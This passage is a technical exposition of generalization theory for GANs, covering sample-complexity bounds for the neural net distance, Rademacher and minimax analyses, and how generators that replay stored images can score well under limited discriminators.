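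The same argument gives no useful bound for the Wasserstein distance because the net is too large. For 1-Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional cube, the logarithm of the net's size grows like (1/ε)^d, so the union bound would require a number of samples exponential in d. Networks with p parameters avoid this because p numbers describe each of them completely.

### Why the bound survives training

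Theorem 3.1 takes ν as fixed before anyone draws the samples, whereas a trained generator depends on the training data.

Corollary 3.1 extends the bound to every iteration of training. Let G(1), …, G(K) be the generators at the K iterations, with log K ≤ p. If m satisfies the same condition, possibly with a different constant, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), the following bound holds for all K generators at once. The neural net distance between μ̂ and a fresh sample from each generator is within ε of the distance between μ and that generator's distribution.

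The reason is that the objective is a sum of two halves, and the generator appears in only one. In the real-data half, the proof showed that

|E_μ[φ(D_v)] − E_μ̂[φ(D_v)]| ≤ ε/2 for every v

Whether a training set has this property depends only on the set and the discriminator class. The generator does not affect it, even if it has memorized every image.

The generated half does depend on the generator, but new seeds can be drawn once training has fixed G(t), so the original argument applies to their outputs. A union bound over the K iterations multiplies the bound on the failure probability by K. A slightly larger c reduces the bound for each iteration to e^(−2p), and K e^(−2p) is at most e^(−p) when log K ≤ p. For a discriminator with a million parameters, K could be as large as e^1,000,000, so the number of iterations is not a restriction in practice.

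The corollary compares the whole training set with at least m fresh generated samples, so it does not apply to the loss a practitioner watches during training. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, computed each update from batches of 64, which give a much noisier estimate.

Separating the two halves also helps in other settings. Kühl and Gottschalk studied GANs that learn from a single time series of a chaotic system, such as a turbulent flow, where successive observations are not independent. They split the error in the same way and needed a new concentration inequality only for the real-data half, because the random seeds are still independent. Their bound on the generated half has to hold for all generators in the class at once, unlike the one in Corollary 3.1, because they fit the generator to the same seeds that appear in the bound.

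### How many samples the bound asks for

Arora and colleagues leave the constant c unspecified. Suppose that c, L, L_φ and Δ all equal 1, that the discriminator has a million parameters and that the desired accuracy is ε = 0.1. The condition becomes

m ≥ 10^6 × log(10^7) / 0.01 ≈ 1.6 × 10^9

or about 1.6 billion real images. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images, and even CelebA, with its 200,000 faces, would have to be about 8,000 times larger.

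In this example r is 0.0125 and log N is about 5.1 million, so keeping every constant in the proof raises the required number of samples to roughly 19 billion, which corresponds to c = 12. A more careful proof could reduce this number, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

L matters much less, because it is inside the logarithm. Raising it from one to a million increases the 1.6 billion only to 3.0 billion. Halving ε to 0.05 increases it to 6.7 billion. With ε kept at 0.1 and 25 million parameters, about the size of the discriminators that Huang and colleagues compared, it would be 48 billion.

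With 200,000 images, a discriminator with a million parameters and c = 1, the smallest ε that satisfies the theorem's condition is about 7.7. Since d_F never exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. For ε = 0.1 with the same number of images, the discriminator could have only about 250 parameters, fewer than the 785 of a linear score on small grey images.

Given these figures, counting parameters cannot explain why GANs trained on CelebA generalize, if they do. These GANs may still generalize, because the bound is only a sufficient condition. Counting parameters also fails to explain why classifiers generalize, since networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on test data.

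The theorem does explain how the neural net distance differs in kind from the Wasserstein distance. In the theorem, the number of samples needed depends on the discriminator, which the designer chooses, and not on the dimension or complexity of the data. A billion samples is a lot, but far fewer than the 10^20 that Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated for the Wasserstein distance at the same accuracy.

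Held-out data give much more precise information about a discriminator that is already trained. If its scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its average score over 10,000 unused real images is within about 0.014 of the true average with 95 per cent probability. The gap between this average and its average over fresh generated images is a lower bound on d_F(μ, ν), up to sampling error. An upper bound is harder to get because another network of the same design might separate the distributions better, and ruling that out requires a result that holds for every network in the class.

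The later paper *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) measures the discriminator class by its Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the discriminators can fit random labels, instead of by its number of parameters. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) uses the size of the network's weights and proves that the plain empirical estimate has the best possible worst-case dependence on that size and on the sample size.

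## Bounds for the generator that training selects

Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues bounds the error in measuring a generator's distance from μ, whether the generator is good or bad. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares the trained generator with the best one that the same network design allows.

Let ν_m be the distribution of a generator trained on m real examples. Training is rarely perfect, so suppose that it comes within ε_opt of the smallest possible distance to the sample:

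d_F(μ̂, ν_m) ≤ min over ν of d_F(μ̂, ν) + ε_opt

The minimum runs over all distributions that the generator can produce as its parameters vary. The excess distance compares ν_m with the best of them under the true distribution:

excess distance = d_F(μ, ν_m) − min over ν of d_F(μ, ν)

Suppose μ is a fair coin and the generator can only produce coins that land heads with probability at least 0.7. If all scores from 0 to 1 are allowed, the distance between two coins is the difference in their probabilities of heads, so the best generator is 0.2 away from μ. If training returns a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, its distance from μ is 0.25 and its excess distance is 0.05.

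### The basic inequality

For φ(t) = t, the proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let ν* be the best generator under μ. Going from μ to ν_m by way of the sample gives

d_F(μ, ν_m) ≤ d_F(μ, μ̂) + d_F(μ̂, ν_m)

Training made the last term nearly as small as possible, so it is at most d_F(μ̂, ν*) + ε_opt. A second use of the triangle inequality gives d_F(μ̂, ν*) ≤ d_F(μ̂, μ) + d_F(μ, ν*). Adding these up and subtracting d_F(μ, ν*) from both sides leaves

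excess distance ≤ 2 d_F(μ, μ̂) + ε_opt

The bound has a factor of 2 because sampling error can make the chosen generator look better than it is and also make the best one look worse. Suppose 1,000 flips of a fair coin give 520 heads, so that d_F(μ, μ̂) = 0.02, and that the generator can produce only two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.5 and 0.539. Their distances from the sample are 0.020 and 0.019, so training picks the biased coin, whose excess distance of 0.039 is close to the bound of 0.04.

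The bound improves if the generator is flexible enough to match any sample exactly, since d_F(μ̂, ν_m) is then at most ε_opt and the factor 2 disappears. Birrell (2024) proves a tighter bound under a condition of this kind in *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals*. A generator that can memorize the training set gets a better guarantee than one that cannot, because the training set is close to μ under d_F.

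The inequality also splits the trained generator's distance from μ into three parts:

d_F(μ, ν_m) ≤ min over ν of d_F(μ, ν) + 2 d_F(μ, μ̂) + ε_opt

The minimum is the modelling error, which falls as the generator class grows. The sampling error, 2 d_F(μ, μ̂), depends on the discriminator class and the amount of data. The optimization error ε_opt depends on the training algorithm, and the theorem takes it as given.

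The sampling error may not be the largest part in practice. In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, a newly trained discriminator separated real images from generated ones with accuracy 1. The distance between the training images and the generator was therefore evidently close to its maximum for discriminators of that design, so the modelling and optimization errors together must have been large, whatever the size of the training set.

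Jiao et al. and Birrell allow the final distance to use a larger class of functions than the discriminators used in training, so they add a fourth part, the error from approximating the larger class with the smaller one. In Jiao et al.'s analysis, a large enough generator class removes the modelling error if one Lipschitz constant holds for all the discriminators.

The modelling error enters the inequality with a factor of exactly 1. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) considers bounds that multiply it by a constant C. The paper shows that requiring C = 1 may force a larger sampling error, although C = 1 seems the natural choice because unlimited data would allow exact minimization. For the neural net distance, the sampling error term with C = 1 is 2 d_F(μ, μ̂), which is small when the discriminator class is small.

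### Why the generator's size does not appear

The bound holds however large a generator class training searches, because the sampling error measures only the distance between μ and its own sample. Corollary 3.1 of Arora and colleagues holds for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues call the result "seemingly-surprising" and explain that the measure of success depends on the discriminators. A small discriminator class keeps the sampling error small partly by making the test easier.

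They also assume that training uses the exact generated distribution ν, as if the number of seeds were unlimited. If training instead fitted the generator to a fixed batch of seeds, the generator's size would matter again.

A bound that doesn't depend on the generator class can be loose. If the class contains only one distribution, training can only select that one, so the excess distance is zero, but the bound is the same as for a huge class. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani that includes the complexity of the generator class, and suggest that it could tighten their own bound.

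### Rademacher complexity

The ε-net proof already bounds the remaining quantity, d_F(μ, μ̂). The 19 billion images it required for a million parameters also keep the excess distance to at most 0.1 plus ε_opt. Zhang and colleagues instead bounded d_F(μ, μ̂) using Rademacher complexity, which does not require a count of parameters.

Draw m samples X_1, …, X_m from μ, and give each a random sign τ_i that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of F is

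R_m(F) = E[ max over f in F of (2/m) Σ τ_i f(X_i) ]

The signs are random noise, so the complexity measures how well the best function in the class can fit noise. (Some papers leave out the factor 2.) If F contains a single function, the complexity is zero, because the signs average out. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and the sample points are distinct, then some function in F equals τ_i at the i-th point for every i. The complexity is then 2 for every m, so the bound isn't useful however much data there is.

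The random signs come from comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample of size m from μ. The true average of f is its expected average on the second sample, so the expected largest gap between E_μ[f] and E_μ̂[f] is at most the expected largest gap between the two sample averages. Swapping the i-th points of the two samples doesn't change their joint distribution, so multiplying the i-th difference by a random sign leaves the expected largest gap unchanged. Separating the sum by sample then bounds this quantity by two equal terms that add up to R_m(F).

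This controls the average gap. For a single training set, McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity strays from its average when no one sample has much influence. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, replacing one sample changes the largest gap by at most 2Δ/m. Together with the basic inequality, this gives Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose F contains −f whenever it contains f. With probability at least 1 − δ,

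excess distance ≤ 2R_m(F) + 2Δ √(2 log(1/δ) / m) + ε_opt

The discriminators in the previous section give scores from 0 to 1, and their class contains 1 − D whenever it contains D. Subtracting 1/2 from every score makes the class satisfy the condition with Δ = 1/2 and leaves the distance unchanged. For 200,000 images and δ = 0.05, the middle term is only about 0.005, so the bound depends almost entirely on R_m(F).

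Work on classifiers had already produced the tools for bounding it. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of the general Rademacher bound and of Dudley's entropy integral, which Zhang and colleagues use next.

### From complexity back to parameters and weights

Corollary 3.3 of Zhang and colleagues applies the theorem to discriminators with p parameters, each between −1 and 1. As in the previous section, L limits how fast a score can change as the parameters vary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

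excess distance ≤ C/√m + ε_opt, where C = 16 √(2π) · p · L + 2Δ √(2 log(1/δ))

The number of parameters p is outside the square root because Dudley's method produces two factors of √p. The method uses ε-nets of every fineness r instead of a single net, and integrates √(log N(r)) over r, where N(r) is the size of the net. For the cube of allowed parameters, N(r) is about (√p/r)^p. The square root of its logarithm contributes one factor of √p, and integrating over r up to √p contributes the other.

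With a million parameters and L = 1, we need about 1.6 × 10^17 images to reduce the first part of the bound to 0.1, far more than the ε-net proof requires. Most of the difference comes from the range of the parameters. The previous section kept them in a ball of radius 1, while the corners of this cube are √p = 1,000 from the centre. Shrinking the cube to fit inside the ball replaces p with √p in the bound, which reduces the requirement to about 160 billion images. Birrell obtains the same √p for the whole unit ball.

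The constant L is also a bigger problem here, because it multiplies the bound instead of appearing inside a logarithm. Raising L from one to a million multiplies the required sample size by 10^12. Stopping Dudley's integral at 2Δ would recover the logarithm, since the scores of two discriminators never differ by more than 2Δ.

Other discriminator classes show that parameters are not the essential measure of size. For a single artificial neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, whichever is larger, Zhang and colleagues assume data of length at most 1 and weights of total length 1. They prove

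excess distance ≤ (4√2 + 4√(log(1/δ))) / √m + ε_opt

With 200,000 images and δ = 0.05, the sampling part is about 0.028, whatever the dimension. The same proof covers networks with any number of such neurons in one hidden layer, if the absolute values of their output weights add up to at most 1. The extra neurons increase neither the bound nor the distance, because a weighted average of neurons never separates two distributions better than the best neuron in it.

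The discriminator class can also be infinite-dimensional. Some GANs use the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains smooth functions. For these GANs, Corollary 3.4 bounds the sampling error by a term proportional to 1/√m, with a constant that depends on the largest value of the kernel.

For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues remove p in their appendix using a bound from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. This bound uses the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The complexity grows with the product of these norms and with the distance of each matrix from a reference matrix fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the success of spectral normalization, a technique that keeps the norms small during training.

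The required sample sizes are still discouragingly large. For a five-layer network with no layer wider than 512, spectral norms of 1 and data of length at most 1, the bound applies only above about two billion samples if the weights may take any values that these norms allow. Networks whose weights stay near the reference matrices need fewer samples, so the bound can reflect a kind of simplicity that a parameter count doesn't measure.

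### Whether a better estimate is possible

Arora and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating the neural net distance may be large because the proof is loose or because the problem is hard. In *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, Ji and Liang examined the second possibility by asking how accurately any method could estimate d_F(μ, ν) from m real and n generated samples, including methods more sophisticated than computing the distance between the two sets of samples.

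Their lower bound uses Le Cam's method, which considers two situations that have different true distances but produce almost the same data. No estimator can reliably tell them apart, so every estimator must make a substantial error in at least one. For example, 1,000 flips are too few to reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.505, so no estimator can reliably determine whether the flipped coin's distance from a fair one is 0 or 0.005. Ji and Liang use pairs of Gaussians whose means differ by an amount proportional to 1/√m, and show that some network in the class detects the difference in means.

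Consider ReLU networks with k layers, and let M be the product of the largest allowed Frobenius norms of the layers. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If every data point has length at most Γ, then for any estimator there are distributions for which the error is at least

0.17 Γ M · max(1/√m, 1/√n)

with probability at least 1/4. For the plain distance between the two samples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

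√2 Γ M (2√(k log 2) + √(log(1/δ)) + √2) (1/√m + 1/√n)

The upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the sample sizes, the length of the data and the product of the weight norms, so the plain estimate has the best possible rate. The bounds still differ by a numerical constant and a factor of √k. For five layers, equal sample sizes and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is a little over a hundred times the lower one.

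The paper leaves open how to close the gap in depth. A known depth-independent complexity bound would remove √k, but the error would then fall like m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2). That is an improvement only when the network has far more layers than there are samples.

With 200,000 samples of each kind, five layers and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 0.043 Γ M, which is useful if M is close to 1. In the example with layers of width 512, however, a matrix with spectral norm 1 can have a Frobenius norm of about 22.6. Four such layers make M about 262,000 and the bound about 11,000, while the distance cannot exceed 2. The lower bound does not rule out a much smaller upper bound here, because it applies to the class of all networks within the Frobenius limits, and the class of networks with spectral norm 1 is much smaller.

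Ji and Liang also treat data without a maximum length, provided that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. A single extreme sample could then change an average by any amount, so McDiarmid's inequality does not apply, and they prove a new inequality for such data. The rate remains 1/√m + 1/√n, but √(k + d) replaces √k in the upper bound, where d is the dimension of the data. Limiting the sum of absolute weights into each neuron, instead of the Frobenius norm, reduces d to log d in the complexity term, but a factor of √d remains in the term for the confidence level. Dimension matters here because a Gaussian vector with unit variance in each coordinate has length about √d. For bounded data, the same effect enters through Γ, which can be as large as 111 for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

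The paper's complexity bounds can also be used in Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues, so the excess distance can depend on weight norms and depth in the same way. *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes later work on GAN training that includes both the discriminator and the generator. For ReLU networks, the upper and lower bounds in that work again match in their dependence on sample size and weight norms.

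### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic inequality concerns a difference of two averages, but many GANs, including the original one, have a nonlinear objective. The nonlinearity hardly matters if the generated distribution is known exactly during training, because one can write the objective so that the real-data term is still a plain average. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove the same bound for objectives of the original GAN's type, with probability at least 1 − 2δ instead of 1 − δ.

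Birrell drops the assumption of exact knowledge and allows a limited number n of random seeds. His objectives replace the average over generated data with a nonlinear functional. In the KL divergence version, log E_ν[e^f] replaces E_ν[f]. The general form also contains a shift that may take any value, so we cannot assume in advance that the functional is bounded or has a limited slope. Birrell shows that if the discriminators' scores lie in a fixed interval, the best shift lies in an interval of the same length. For the Jensen–Shannon version, the scores must span less than log 2, or about 0.69.

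The resulting bound has one sampling error for the real data and another for the seeds. The error for the seeds depends on how well the discriminator and generator together can fit noise, so the bound again depends on the generator's size. But seeds are easy to generate in large numbers. With m = 50,000 real images and n = 50 million seeds, 1/√n is about 32 times smaller than 1/√m, and the error for the seeds becomes negligible if the two networks have comparable complexity.

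Birrell also weakens the assumption on the data by letting L vary from one data point to another, as long as the average of L² is finite. For many networks L grows in proportion to the norm of the input, so a finite second moment of the data is enough. This covers some heavy-tailed distributions that Ji and Liang's condition excludes. Birrell motivates the change partly by citing experiments in which GANs with nonlinear objectives learned heavy-tailed data that the Wasserstein GAN failed to learn.

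All these results assume independent training examples, but Kühl and Gottschalk train on a single chaotic time series, whose points are dependent. If the system is chaotic enough, averages along the series still concentrate around their long-term values. Kühl and Gottschalk therefore replace McDiarmid's inequality with one by Chazottes and Gouëzel that makes this concentration precise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between μ and the trained generator is then at most a constant times √(log m / m) once the sample size m is large enough. The theorem gives no upper limit on how large m must be, and this threshold can differ from one series to another.

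This distance is much stronger than d_F, and the conditions are correspondingly strict. The real density must be smooth and stay above a positive constant throughout the unit cube. The generators and discriminators are smooth functions, not neural networks, and must have more derivatives than about half the dimension, which is over 6,000 for 64 by 64 pixel colour images. The theorem shows that the rate does not require independence, but it does not cover GANs trained on images of turbulence.

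In the table, m is the number of real samples and n the number of generated ones. The rates leave out modelling and optimization errors.

| Result | What it bounds | Main assumption | Rate | Dependence on network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 | Accuracy of the distance | Parameters in a unit ball, at least m samples of each kind | √(log m / m) | √p, with L inside a logarithm |
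| Zhang and colleagues, Corollary 3.3 | Excess distance | Parameters between −1 and 1, unlimited seeds | 1/√m | p · L |
| Zhang and colleagues, appendix | Excess distance | Limited spectral norms, unlimited seeds | log m / √m | Product of spectral norms, distance from reference matrices |
| Ji and Liang | Accuracy of the distance | Bounded data | 1/√m + 1/√n | Product of Frobenius norms, times √depth |
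| Birrell | Excess divergence | Bounded scores, finite second moments, parameters in a unit ball | 1/√m + 1/√n | √p for the discriminator; both networks' parameters in the seed term |
| Kühl and Gottschalk | Jensen–Shannon divergence | One chaotic run, very smooth densities | √(log m / m) | No networks |

Other work bounds different objects. PAC-Bayesian bounds concern a probability distribution over trained models, and typically get looser the further that distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) cites Mbacke, Clerc and Germain (2023) for bounds of this kind on adversarial generative models. The work that *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* summarizes also includes a bound that takes the training algorithm into account, for stochastic gradient training after several passes over the data. *Seasoning Generative Models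 for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026) applies Rademacher complexity outside GANs. It uses a set of discriminators to refine an existing model, such as a diffusion model, and bounds the refined model's gap from the data distribution in terms of that set's complexity.

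## What a small distance guarantees about samples and what it lets through

Suppose training has gone well and there was enough data for the bounds to apply, so that d_F(μ, ν) = 0.05. By the definition of the distance, every discriminator D in F then satisfies

|E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]| ≤ 0.05

Anything that a network in F can compute from a single image therefore has nearly the same average on real and generated images. For example, F might contain a detector that outputs 1 when it finds a defect, such as mismatched eyes, and 0 otherwise. If this detector flags 2 per cent of real images, it flags at most 7 per cent of generated ones.

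The guarantee covers every test in F at once, including tests thought of after training, because the distance is a maximum over all of F. It can also ensure variety. If F contains a detector for each of ten equally common kinds of object, a generator that leaves out one kind has a distance of at least 0.1. A generator with a distance of 0.05 must produce all ten, each in between 5 and 15 per cent of its images.

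The test must belong to F, meaning that a network with the discriminator's architecture and weights in the allowed range can compute it. A graded defect score may belong to F even if the yes-or-no version does not, because a sharp threshold requires large weights.

Arora and colleagues conclude that if the visual cortex is itself a deep network, or some other network of moderate capacity, then a small neural net distance is in principle enough to make samples look realistic to people, even if the generator has not learned μ. This also requires that a network in F can reproduce a person's judgement of a picture. Limited capacity does not ensure this, because a network of the same size but a different design may be outside F. The argument also covers only judgements of one picture at a time. Someone who looks at a page of samples can notice that two are the same, which no function of a single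 image can detect directly.

There is some evidence that distances based on trained networks agree with human judgment. Gulrajani and colleagues cite experiments by Im and colleagues (2018) that compared sets of 100 generated images. In the vast majority of cases, the set that scored better on these distances was also the one human judges preferred. That supports using such distances to rank generators, but it does not show that human vision lies in any particular F.

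### Rare failures

The guarantee concerns averages, so it allows failures that are bad but rare. Suppose a generator draws from μ itself with probability 1 − ε and otherwise outputs garbage from an arbitrary distribution ρ. For any D,

E_ν[D] − E_μ[D] = ε (E_ρ[D] − E_μ[D])

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most ε in absolute value, and d_F(μ, ν) ≤ ε however bad the garbage is. With ε = 0.05, one image in twenty could be pure static. A person who looks at twenty samples would have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one image of static.

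The same calculation works for missing data. If a generator reproduces μ perfectly except that it never produces a mode of probability w, its distance from μ is at most w. A generator can therefore be within 0.05 of μ and never produce a feature that 3 per cent of real images have.

Neither example depends on the discriminators being small, because the total variation distance, which allows every function with scores from 0 to 1, is also at most ε or w in these cases. Limited discriminators miss a different kind of failure, which can affect every image the generator produces.

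### A generator with a short list of images

Suppose a generator stores m images drawn at random from μ and outputs one of them at random each time. Its distribution is the empirical distribution μ̂. By Corollary 3.2 of Arora and colleagues, if m is as large as their Theorem 3.1 requires, then d_{F,φ}(μ, μ̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). Ignoring constants, about p log(p)/ε² stored images are enough to bring the generator within ε of μ in this distance.

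The result follows from one half of the proof of Theorem 3.1. For m of this size, that proof showed that the average of φ(D) over the sample is within ε/2 of its average over μ, for every D in F at once. Since F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D, the same holds for φ(1 − D). The discriminator's objective against the replaying generator therefore satisfies

E_μ[φ(D)] + E_μ̂[φ(1 − D)] ≤ E_μ[φ(D) + φ(1 − D)] + ε/2 ≤ 2φ(1/2) + ε/2

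The last step uses the concavity of φ. Subtracting 2φ(1/2) gives a distance of at most ε/2, which is slightly better than the corollary's bound. Almost any random selection of images works.

With a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and all the constants equal to 1, the list contains 1.6 billion images. That is small compared with the variety of real pictures, since twenty independent features of a face with ten settings each already give 10^20 combinations.

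A generator of practical size could not store such a list pixel by pixel. At 12,288 numbers per image, the list would contain about 2 × 10^13 numbers, while the networks that Huang and colleagues compared have about 25 million parameters. The corollary is best read as a statement about the objective, which can be almost perfect for a generator that clearly has not learned μ.

For weaker discriminators, the list can be much shorter. For a single ReLU neuron and 200,000 images, the bound of Zhang and colleagues puts twice the distance between μ and μ̂ at no more than 0.028, so a generator that only replays a dataset the size of CelebA is within 0.014 of μ. Single neurons are enough to make d_F a true metric, so this distance is never zero, but it is too small to matter.

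### Why the usual checks miss it

This failure differs from memorizing the training set, because the corollary holds even when the images on the list are draws from μ that do not appear in the training data.

Researchers often check a generator for copying by finding the training image nearest to each of its samples. If the generator repeats new images that don't resemble any training image, this check won't detect the repetition, however often it happens, because it doesn't compare the samples with each other.

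Held-out data do not help either, because the corollary bounds the distance from μ̂ to μ itself, which is what one would measure with unlimited fresh real images. Arora and colleagues note that the proof still works if the discriminator is given many more samples from μ, because it is limited by its capacity. A discriminator with p parameters cannot store which of 1.6 billion images are on the list.

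For the same reason, adding training data eventually has little effect on the best achievable distance. If the training set is a thousand times larger than m, a generator that replays m images from it is already within ε of μ. Distances can't be negative, so the other images can lower the best achievable distance by at most ε. They do make the measured distance more accurate, and they may lead training to a more varied generator, but the objective doesn't require that variety.

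A larger discriminator raises the number of images that the list needs. Gulrajani and colleagues measured this by training convolutional networks from scratch to separate a generator's images from a test set. To score better than a well-trained GAN, it took 32,768 memorized ImageNet images, at 32 by 32 pixels, with a small network and more than a million with a network that had four times as many channels in each layer.

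Similar results were known in the study of pseudorandomness. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) shows that a generator can succeed even against all discriminators of polynomial size without having learned μ.

### One number with two meanings

It is no coincidence that Theorem 3.1 and Corollary 3.2 require the same m. The bound on the excess distance in the previous section was

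excess distance ≤ 2 d_F(μ, μ̂) + ε_opt

where d_F(μ, μ̂) is the sampling error. It is also the distance from μ to a generator that replays the m training images, since that generator's distribution is μ̂. The generalization bound is strong when this number is small, and the replaying generator does well when this number is small. A designer who makes one of them small makes the other small too.

If d_F(μ, μ̂) = 0.03, a perfectly trained generator's distance to μ is at most 0.06 above the smallest in its class, but a generator that replays the training set is within 0.03 of μ. A stronger discriminator class might raise the replaying generator's distance to 0.4. The bound would then allow an excess distance of 0.8, which is almost no guarantee.

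Bounds of this type therefore can never show that a trained generator is better than one that replays the training sample. They compare μ with ν_m through the sample, so they always include the term d_F(μ, μ̂), which is the replaying generator's distance from μ. Even with perfect training, the bound is no lower than this distance. The trained generator may well be better, but showing that requires other evidence.

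A small discriminator set keeps the training and test distances close together, but it does not penalize memorizing. Under the distance that such a set defines, the memorized sample is already very close to the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the set should be small enough "to go beyond memorizing samples".

In the Gaussian example, the Wasserstein distance is useless for judging a generator from samples because the distance between μ and μ̂ is large. For the same reason, the true Wasserstein distance from μ is large for a generator that replays the data, so it can be used to detect the copying.

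Gulrajani and colleagues give a version of the argument that applies to any distance, not just neural net distances. Suppose one can always estimate a distance to within ε from m generated samples. Now suppose a good generator is replaced by one that stores m² of its outputs and draws from them at random. A batch of m draws has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no repeats, and such a batch looks exactly like one from the good generator. The estimate must be accurate for both generators, so their true distances from μ differ by less than 2ε. Any distance that is easy to estimate from generated samples is therefore insensitive to additional variety beyond a certain level.

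One proposed test of a useful generator is whether its distribution ν is closer to the true distribution μ than the training set μ̂ is, so that d(μ, ν) < d(μ, μ̂). The test is only meaningful if the distance is hard enough to estimate. On CIFAR-10, a GAN passed when the distance was measured with a convolutional network. Its distance from the test images was 12.9, compared with 14.7 for the stored training set. (These distances are not limited to the range from 0 to 1.) FID ranked the training set ahead of the GAN.

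Such a measurement has its own sampling error, since a network that can overfit to the generator's images can also overfit to the test set. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs with different settings and compared their distances measured with 10,000 test images to those measured with 1,290,000. The two sets of distances were strongly correlated, so a small test set may be safe for ranking models even though the distances are biased.

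### When the gap between training and test data says nothing

With a classifier, a large gap between training and test error is the standard sign of overfitting. For a generator, the triangle inequality limits what this gap can show:

|d(μ̂_train, ν) − d(μ̂_test, ν)| ≤ d(μ̂_train, μ̂_test)

If the two sets of real images are close under the distance, the gap is small for every generator, including one that copies training images. The d_F distance between the two sets is at most the sum of their sampling errors, so the better d_F generalizes, the less we can learn from the gap.

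In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained diffusion models on small subsets of CIFAR-10, starting from 2,048 images, for long enough that the models began to reproduce training images. Throughout training, FID and a simplified form of the Wasserstein distance were almost the same for the training images as for the test images, so neither measure detected the change from new images to copies. Marion and Wu recommend treating novelty, meaning the absence of copies, separately from fidelity, meaning closeness to the true distribution.

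The convolutional network of Gulrajani and colleagues did show a large gap, with the stored training set at a distance of 0.0002 from the training images and 14.7 from the test images. This is consistent with the inequality because the training and test images are themselves 14.7 apart under this distance.

A discriminator that can detect a generator that only replays stored images can still fail when the generator adds noise to them. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* describes an experiment with handwritten digits and a discriminator of roughly 930,000 parameters. The generator picked one of 1,000 stored digits and added fresh random noise to each pixel. Its output scored much better against the test set than all 60,000 clean training images did, although the noise was plainly visible. The discriminator detects stored images by learning them, and fresh noise means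 it never receives the same image twice.

A network should be able to detect the noise itself. When the experimenters drew the noisy images once and kept them fixed, it did, and more noise gave a worse score. The good score in the first case is therefore probably due partly to a discriminator that was not fully optimized. For images from actual GANs, the two procedures gave similar results, so this effect seems to play only a small role there.

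### Encoder-decoder GANs

One proposed remedy is to give the discriminator more information. Encoder-decoder GANs, of which BiGAN and ALI are the best known, train a third network, the encoder E, which estimates the seed that would produce a given image x. The discriminator then receives either a real image with its estimated seed, (x, E(x)), or a generated image with its actual seed, (G(z), z).

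If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, the encoder E should have learned to invert the generator. Researchers hoped this would produce seeds that describe an image's content and would also reduce mode collapse. Corollary 3.2 does not carry over directly, because a generator with mode collapse now needs a matching encoder to fool the discriminator. That encoder should be smaller than the discriminator, so that the discriminator could in principle compute E itself and check the pairs. Nobody knows how to write down a small network that encodes natural images.

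Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, avoided the problem with an encoder that ignores the content of the image. They assume that real images contain a little noise, for example that every hundredth pixel value is a random Gaussian number. In a 64 by 64 colour image that is 122 values out of 12,288, which would hardly be noticeable. The encoder outputs these values as the seed and needs only one weight per value to do so.

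The generator stores m clean images and divides the possible seeds into m equally likely blocks. Given a seed z in block i, it takes the i-th stored image and writes z into the noise pixels. The encoder recovers z exactly from the result, so every generated pair passes a discriminator's check that E(G(z)) = z. A generated pair differs from a real pair only in that its noise determines which stored image appears.

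To show that limited discriminators miss this difference, first fix one discriminator and average over all the ways of choosing the m stored images. Each stored image is a random draw from the clean images, so the average score of generated pairs then equals that of real pairs. For one particular choice, the average is made up of m independent parts, one for each block, and McDiarmid's inequality keeps it close to its expected value. An ε-net extends the result to all discriminators with p parameters, as in Theorem 3.1. The number of stored images is

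m = p Δ² log²(p Δ L L_φ/ε) / ε²

and the objective is then within ε of zero, its best possible value. Two failures occur together in this solution: the generator has only m underlying images, and the seeds that the encoder recovers are white noise with no information about what the picture shows.

With a million parameters and the same constants as before, m is about 26 billion, so this generator is even further from a practical size than the plain replaying generator. The assumption about noise is also somewhat artificial. Arora, Risteski and Zhang state that the proof extends to ordinary images if a small network can extract a few random bits from them, but they do not work out this extension.

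Restricting the generator can also prevent copying. Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, point out that the empirical distribution approaches μ at the best possible rate in Wasserstein distance, so requiring that rate does not rule out copying. They require the seed to be recoverable from the image by a function whose values at any two images differ by at most K times the distance between the images. Seeds that are far apart then produce images that are far apart, so the generator cannot map a whole region of seeds to one training image.

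For seeds spread evenly over a k-dimensional cube, they prove that the Wasserstein distance from the generator to any distribution on n images is at least

1 / (2K (1 + (2Vn)^(1/k)))

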